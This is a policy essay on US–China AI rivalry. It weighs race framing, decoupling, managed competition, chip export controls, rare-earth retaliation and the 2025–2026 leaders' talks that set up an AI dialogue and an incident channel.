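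However, the companies want different policies. Anthropic says that the United States must stay ahead of China and should therefore restrict chip exports. Nvidia opposes the restrictions and says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position fits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that want to buy them. Race framing therefore looks more like a convenient argument for policies companies already favour than a shared plan. A better test of sincerity would be whether companies support policies that would help the country win but hurt their own business, but nobody has collected such cases systematically.

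The critics also have funders. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for research centres that shaped the Biden administration's chip policy. Wang's contracts are a reason to check the claim that China could win, but they are not evidence against it.

### Whether the framing is self-fulfilling

The trust dilemma shows how talk of a race could cause one. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will hold back from racing to superintelligence. Given the payoffs in the table, they should hold back too. If American speeches and plans persuade them that the chance is only 40 percent, they should race. American officials would then see a Chinese programme and conclude that they had been right about the race.

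The direct evidence that the race framing could weaken cautious voices in China is mostly anecdotal. When the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the policy researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This account is plausible, but it is one person's remark and does not show that Beijing changed any policy.

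The order of events only partly supports the charge that American talk of an AI race spurred China to compete. China's 2017 plan preceded most of that talk and helped to start it, so influence has not run only from the United States to China. After several years of such talk, China's main AI strategy still focused on adoption. The 2026 five-year plan's reference to general AI could be a response to the United States, but rapid progress in AI would have been reason enough to include it.

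American actions have also fit the race framing less consistently than American rhetoric has. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government fully committed to a race would hardly have approved sales of H200 chips to China. A Chinese official who considered export licences as well as speeches might have concluded that Washington cared about exports at least as much as about superintelligence.

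The effect of race language is hard to separate from the effect of policy, because the United States adopted its chip controls in the same years that this language spread through Washington. The controls would have pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips even if no American official had used the word "race".

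## Decoupling and managed competition in argument and practice

People who talk of a race with China have proposed policies ranging from ending trade with it to selling it more chips. Most are versions of decoupling or managed competition. Supporters of decoupling want to win the rivalry, or at least to stop contributing to China's progress. Supporters of managed competition expect the rivalry to last for decades and want to keep it from becoming a war.

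### What the advocates propose

Decoupling can mean a full break, which would end most trade, investment and research ties, or a partial one. In June 2020 President Trump wrote that the United States kept the option of "a complete decoupling from China". Robert Lighthizer, Trump's trade representative in 2020, argued in *No Trade Is Free* (2023) for "strategic decoupling", which would allow some trade, with tariffs high enough to balance it, tight limits on investment and far less shared technology.

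Broad denial of AI technology would close the whole AI supply chain to China but leave other trade, such as soybeans and furniture, alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that well-enforced chip controls would decide "whether we end up in a unipolar or bipolar world". A year later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs*. If superintelligence is achievable, they would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026).

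The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd set out the best-known version of managed competition in *The Avoidable War* (2022). Under "managed strategic competition", each government tells the other its red lines, above all on Taiwan. The two then compete openly in military strength, trade and technology, and cooperate where their interests overlap. A senior official on each side enforces the arrangement.

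Sullivan had earlier described a narrower technology policy. In October 2022 he said that "chokepoints for foundational technologies" belonged inside a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a short list of items. He later called the chip controls "tailored measures" and denied that they were a technology blockade. But in September 2022 he had dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal has no natural limit, so it conflicts with the promise to keep the list of controlled items short.

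Jon Bateman, of the Carnegie Endowment, argued in detail for partial decoupling in an April 2022 report. He asked officials to state the purpose of each restriction, since stopping espionage, keeping a military edge and gaining bargaining power call for different rules. He also wanted them to put more effort into strengthening American technology than into restricting China's. When the first AI chip controls came out that October, Bateman wrote that Biden was "all-in on taking out China". Bateman and the Biden administration both supported limited restrictions, but they disagreed about whether these controls were limited.

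Nvidia and some officials prefer to keep China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the three best grades of chip. The White House adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have made the same argument. Huang often points out that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China, according to Paul Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*.

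Each policy leads to predictions that evidence could contradict.

| Policy | AI chips for China | What should happen if its supporters are right |
|---|---|---|
| Full break | None | China loses its hold over US supplies, and its growth slows |
| Broad denial | None, and no tools to make them | The gap in compute widens, and later the gap in models |
| Managed competition | Weaker chips under licence | Other trade stays stable, and fewer disputes become crises |
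| Planned dependence | Older chips in quantity | Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, and Huawei grows more slowly |

### Criticisms of decoupling

Critics say that denying China technology speeds up its shift to substitutes. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) argues that companies can't build a billion-dollar business on a technology that the next rule may take away, so they invest in suppliers they can rely on. Castro, who is president of ITIF, a think tank with some corporate funding, accepts that the controls have delayed projects and forced Chinese companies to use worse technology, but thinks the long-run result will be a stronger competitor.

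Supporters of denial can reply that a delay is worth having if AI advances quickly. Chinese buyers have moved to domestic suppliers, but those suppliers can't become stronger competitors without making enough chips, which the controls on equipment and memory still prevent. Castro also cites the many downloads of new Chinese models. The downloads show that the models are popular, but many people who download them run them on Nvidia chips.

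Critics also say that decoupling divides allies. A control on chipmaking machines benefits every ally, but the country that makes the machines bears most of the cost. Suppose a control gives the allies security worth 10 units, including 1 for the Netherlands, and costs Dutch companies 3 units in lost sales. The group gains 7, but the Dutch government would refuse unless its allies compensated or pressed it. Dutch and Japanese rules on advanced machines took effect in the summer and autumn of 2023, almost a year after the American ones.

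Frequent changes in US policy make cooperation harder. An ally may give up sales to support an American rule, only for Washington to drop the rule a year later. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the result as "the worst of both worlds", because the president relaxed chip controls while Congress tried to tighten them. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan could not tell which policy to plan for.

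Chatham House proposes three layers of controls, agreed with allies: limits on compute for training, limits on what users can ask of powerful models, and identity checks on cloud customers. An adversary with an even chance of getting past each layer would get past all three one time in eight. But someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on chips they already own avoids the last two layers. Allies would also have to agree on all three sets of rules, and they have struggled to agree on one.

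### Rare-earth retaliation and the 2025 truce

The most serious objection to decoupling is that China can retaliate. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 percent of them. Manufacturers need these metals for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, and cannot quickly find another supplier.

| US action | Chinese action |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: new controls on memory and chipmaking equipment | 3 December 2024: ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
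| 2 April 2025: tariffs on most countries | 4 April 2025: licences for exports of seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025: Affiliates Rule | 9 October 2025: controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods that contain Chinese ones |

The Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. China's October rules copied another American method, the foreign direct product rule's control of goods made abroad, and applied it to goods containing Chinese materials.

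Triolo presents China's rare-earth controls mainly as retaliation for US chip controls, while the Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), attributes them to tariffs. The dates suggest that both are partly right. The December 2024 ban came one day after a chip rule, but the April 2025 licensing requirements, which did the most damage, came two days after tariffs. Cutting back chip controls might therefore not have prevented the shortage. Triolo also says that Beijing had been preparing its licensing system since 2022, so American actions may have affected when China used the system more than whether it built one.

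Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend its October controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and several other minerals. The United States would cut a tariff by ten percentage points and suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. China also promised to let Nexperia's Chinese factories resume exports. The Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, the day after the Affiliates Rule appeared. Beijing had responded by blocking shipments that European carmakers needed.

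The White House said the licences amounted to removing every mineral control China had imposed since 2023. But a year later, exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the seven elements controlled in April 2025, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift. The American government said in September 2026 that officials were still trying to return shipments to "appropriate levels", which supports the newsletter's account.

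Supporters of a full break see the episode as proof that the United States depends too much on China, and they want Washington to find other suppliers of rare earths as fast as it can. Triolo answers that replacing even part of the supply chain will take many years and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Both can be right. Reducing the dependence would make the United States safer in the long run, but tightening controls on China before it has other suppliers invites retaliation while it is still vulnerable.

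### Criticisms of managed competition

Triolo's main complaint is that the small yard grew. Officials came to treat chips, chipmaking tools, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security. Since 2022 the United States has added more than a thousand Chinese companies to its lists. In October 2022 it classed chips made with 14 or 16 nanometre processes as advanced, although leading factories had already moved on to 7 and 5 nanometres.

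A threshold can also become stricter even if nobody changes it. If the best chips improve by 40 percent a year, the best chip in five years will be 5.4 times as powerful as a threshold set at today's best chip allows (1.4⁵ = 5.4). A threshold that always stays two years behind would remain at about half the performance of the best chip (1.4² = 1.96). A fixed threshold suits a policy of keeping the largest possible lead, while a moving one suits a policy of keeping a constant lead.

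Triolo favours a sliding scale for export controls, with regular reviews and a standing panel of industry advisers. It would allow sales of chips like the H200, set the limit at Nvidia's newest designs, and define advanced chipmaking as 3 or 2 nanometres. Companies would have a clearer rule than they do now, but the advisers would come from an industry that profits from looser limits. Triolo himself is a partner at the business consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge.

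His proposal for memory is harder to defend. Triolo would lift every control on memory chips and the tools for making them. He argues that these controls serve no security purpose and have helped Chinese toolmakers. But memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, so lifting them would probably increase China's AI chip supply more than allowing more sales of the H200, which Chinese companies have been slow to buy.

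In a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, rejected managed competition entirely and argued that the United States should try to win. In their view, Beijing uses talks to gain time, so diplomatic channels and understandings restrain only the American side.

Rudd replies that his framework does not rely on trust. Each side watches the other with its own intelligence services, and keeps to the limits because breaking them would harm its own interests. This works better for things that satellites can detect, such as ships near Taiwan, than for AI, because a government can train or deploy a model without anyone outside noticing.

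Communication channels have also failed when they were most needed. China cut several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Six months later its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Rudd could reply that neither government had adopted his framework. Still, Beijing has withheld contact to show displeasure, and it could do the same with an AI hotline.

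Others fear that a government eager for calm will give up lasting security for short truces. Before the September 2026 summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, described the meeting as a "maintenance check" on earlier promises and urged Washington to avoid strategic concessions. The terms of the truce give this worry some support. A chip that enters China can run for years, but in 2026 China extended its suspension of mineral controls by only two months at a time. Defenders of such deals argue that they give the government time to develop other sources of supply, which is reasonable only if it uses that time.

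### Selling older chips to keep China dependent

The dependence argument has a practical basis, because developers who write software for CUDA have to do extra work to switch to Huawei's chips, and money spent on Nvidia chips does not pay for Huawei's research. Supporters add that sales fund American research and let American companies see what Chinese developers are doing. Triolo says the controls have made this harder to see, partly because American engineers had to leave Chinese chip factories.

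But a buyer who expects another ban has good reason not to become dependent. The United States cut off China's best legal Nvidia chips in October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025. That is three times in a little over four years, or about 0.72 a year. If cut-offs come at random, the chance of at least one in any year is

1 − e^(−0.72) = 51 percent

Suppose a sudden switch to Huawei would cost a company $100 million, and the chance of a cut-off in any year is 51 percent. Nvidia's chips would have to be worth at least $51 million a year more to that company than Huawei's to justify the risk. If the chance were only 10 percent, $10 million would be enough. Companies are therefore more likely to depend on Nvidia if supply is steady, and the United States has not offered a steady supply. The leverage that comes from this dependence is also hard to use, because every cut-off gives buyers more reason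 to leave.

Chinese companies have often wanted the chips anyway. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that China's top AI companies want the H200 for work that domestic chips cannot yet do. She sees a dispute inside the Chinese government between officials who want faster AI development and security officials who will accept American chips only as a stopgap. The security officials have mostly prevailed. American officials may have helped them. Triolo reports that the talk of "addiction" angered Beijing, which then probably told companies not to buy the H20.

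Opponents of sales worry that the grade of chip China is allowed to buy will keep rising. When Lutnick said in July 2025 that China would not get even the third-best chip, the H20 was the best it could buy. Five months later Trump approved sales of the H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now describes as Nvidia's second tier. Sullivan told the New York Times that the approval was "literally handing away our advantage". Few of the chips have reached mainland China, so there has been little chance to see whether sales will erode the American advantage, as opponents fear, or keep China dependent on American technology, as supporters promise.

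### How near superintelligence is

Brookings argues that the right level of control depends on whether superintelligence is close. If it is, a delay of a few years could let American companies get there first and gain a permanent advantage, so the strictest controls might be justified. Otherwise, the same controls give up a large market and speed up China's chip industry for little gain. In February 2026, Brookings judged that AI progress had "hit a wall" and that the Trump administration was therefore right to allow H200 sales.

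Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and American models kept improving quickly for the rest of the year. This progress removes the evidence Brookings gave for thinking superintelligence was far away, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near. By Brookings's own logic, the case for loosening the controls is now weaker.

The argument also treats a question of probability as if it had two answers. Suppose that *p* is the chance that superintelligence arrives while controls still hold China back, and *B* is the benefit of the United States being ahead at that point. Let *D* be the long-run damage from having strengthened China's chip industry if superintelligence does not arrive in time, and *C* the cost in lost sales either way. Strict controls are worthwhile if

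p × B > (1 − p) × D + C

With *B* = 10, *D* = 2 and *C* = 1, *p* has to be above 25 percent. If *B*, the value of being ahead, is only 4, *p* has to be above 50 percent. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely can therefore still support strict controls if they think the advantage would be enormous. Someone who thinks it is very likely could oppose the controls if they doubt that a lead of months would matter, because *B* would then be small.

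Even if superintelligence is near, the controls are justified only if they also slow China down. Smuggling, remote access and more efficient algorithms reduce the delay regardless of when superintelligence arrives. If AI progress plateaued, some reasons for controls would remain, because even at today's level of ability, it matters how many copies of a model a country can run for its armed forces or for cyberattacks.

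A cautious government that is uncertain about the future has a modest reason to prefer strict controls, because it can relax a control later but can't recover chips it has sold. The reason is only modest because the effects of strict controls aren't fully reversible either. Once Chinese developers have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they may not switch back to American ones, and Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that some of this change is already permanent.

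### Leaders' talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

In practice, managed competition has included limited diplomacy on AI. Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. When officials met in Geneva the following May, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about US restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office. However, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

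Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, starting in Beijing in May. They set up a Board of Investment and a separate Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. China promised to address American shortages of several minerals, including yttrium and scandium. AI does not appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), although officials had discussed an AI safety protocol around the time of the Beijing meeting. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition remained unchanged.

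Lee credits Mythos with making China more interested in AI safety. Chinese officials first dismissed the model as hype, then began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyberattack tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. This worry gave Beijing a practical reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication.

In September, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. According to China's foreign ministry, they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported both AI agreements but used the term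 "artificial intelligence".

The agreement on incidents left out most of the details a useful channel needs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither side had explained which incidents would qualify or what it would have to report. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a government will hesitate to report a failure that makes it look careless or reveals what its models can do. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's network, for example, an early warning could keep Beijing from treating it as an attack, but only if officials had already agreed whom to call.

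In a speech on 10 November, described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the United States wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple". He said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to AI chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

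China objected at once. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule long-arm jurisdiction and said it ran counter to understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In a statement carried in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. But the meeting went ahead, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport. Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power.

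After the meeting, Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding he described covers far more than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but is vaguer. A commander who approves 500 targets in a minute takes part in the decision but barely controls it. Neither country can check how the other's command systems work.

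A week after threatening countermeasures, China's commerce ministry extended another suspension, of limits on mineral sales to the United States, until 27 January 2027 (The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026)). Its suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth controls runs until 10 January. Beijing had therefore avoided immediate retaliation but kept the option of retaliating soon after the leaders' next meeting, planned for Miami in December. The episode also counts against Triolo's prediction that rare earths will constrain American policy for a decade, though a few weeks is too short a period to settle it.

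### Controls as bargaining chips

The same control cannot work well as both a security measure and a bargaining chip, because the first requires the other side to believe it will stay whatever they offer, and the second requires them to believe a good enough offer will remove it. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks after issuing it. The suspension showed that Washington valued rare earths more than the rule, and it may also have taught Beijing that retaliation works.

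Bargaining away export controls also weakens Washington's case to its allies. The Dutch government can defend lost sales as necessary for security. That would be harder if the United States exchanged its own controls for soybean purchases, which were part of the 2025 deal, or charged a fee on chips it had called dangerous. Chatham House objects to treating chips as a prize to restrict or trade, because partners need a stable policy to follow.

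A government could avoid the contradiction by keeping one list of items it would never negotiate over, which might include the best chips and the machines that make them, and a second list of items it would openly bargain with. American practice in 2026 looked somewhat like this. Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" against selling China anything better than the H200, while older chips and rules on subsidiaries had been open to change. But the H200 would have been on the first list until December 2025, and an adversary that sees items move from the first list to the second will keep trying to move more.

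Given the timing, officials may have issued the remote-access rule either to close a gap that Chinese companies were using heavily or to gain something they could offer in Miami. If the rule is still in force after the truce expires in January, that will be some evidence that Washington sees it as a security measure.

China's controls raise the same problem. A senior Chinese trade official said in October 2025 that China could not have its rare earths coming back "in missile guidance systems", a security argument much like the American one. Triolo says Beijing is arguably trying to limit its controls to military users. But its October 2025 rules show signs of bargaining, since they covered a wide range of civilian goods and Beijing has suspended them in short stages that match the schedule of talks.

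### Controls and safety talks together

Tight controls have not prevented talks so far. The United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023, a month before the Woodside agreement, and again in November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The talks that produced the Lima statement did not prevent new controls either, as the December 2024 package followed two weeks later.

The controls may keep the talks shallow. China spent part of the Geneva meeting complaining about them, and Triolo expects Beijing to cooperate more if Washington narrows them. The May 2026 summit is slight evidence against this, because it followed the relaxation of the H200 rule yet produced no AI agreement that the White House thought worth announcing. Lee's account suggests that China instead became interested in safety because it feared falling behind in cyber abilities. If so, an American lead may make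 Beijing more willing to talk, though a China that had caught up would have its own reasons to do so.

The choice of negotiators also makes it easy to mix safety with trade. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads for the United States on both, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the September agreement grew out of a meeting of the two countries' economic and trade teams. This gives AI the attention of officials with real influence over policy, but a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could interrupt the incident channel.

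Some forms of cooperation are much more compatible with tight controls than others. An alert about an accident transfers no technology. Sharing test methods is also fairly safe, although the hardest tests can reveal what a country's best models can do. Verified limits on training would be much harder, because each side would have to declare its large data centres and let the other check them. A Chinese company that runs smuggled chips could not declare them honestly without exposing its suppliers, so stricter chip controls give China reason to hide more compute.
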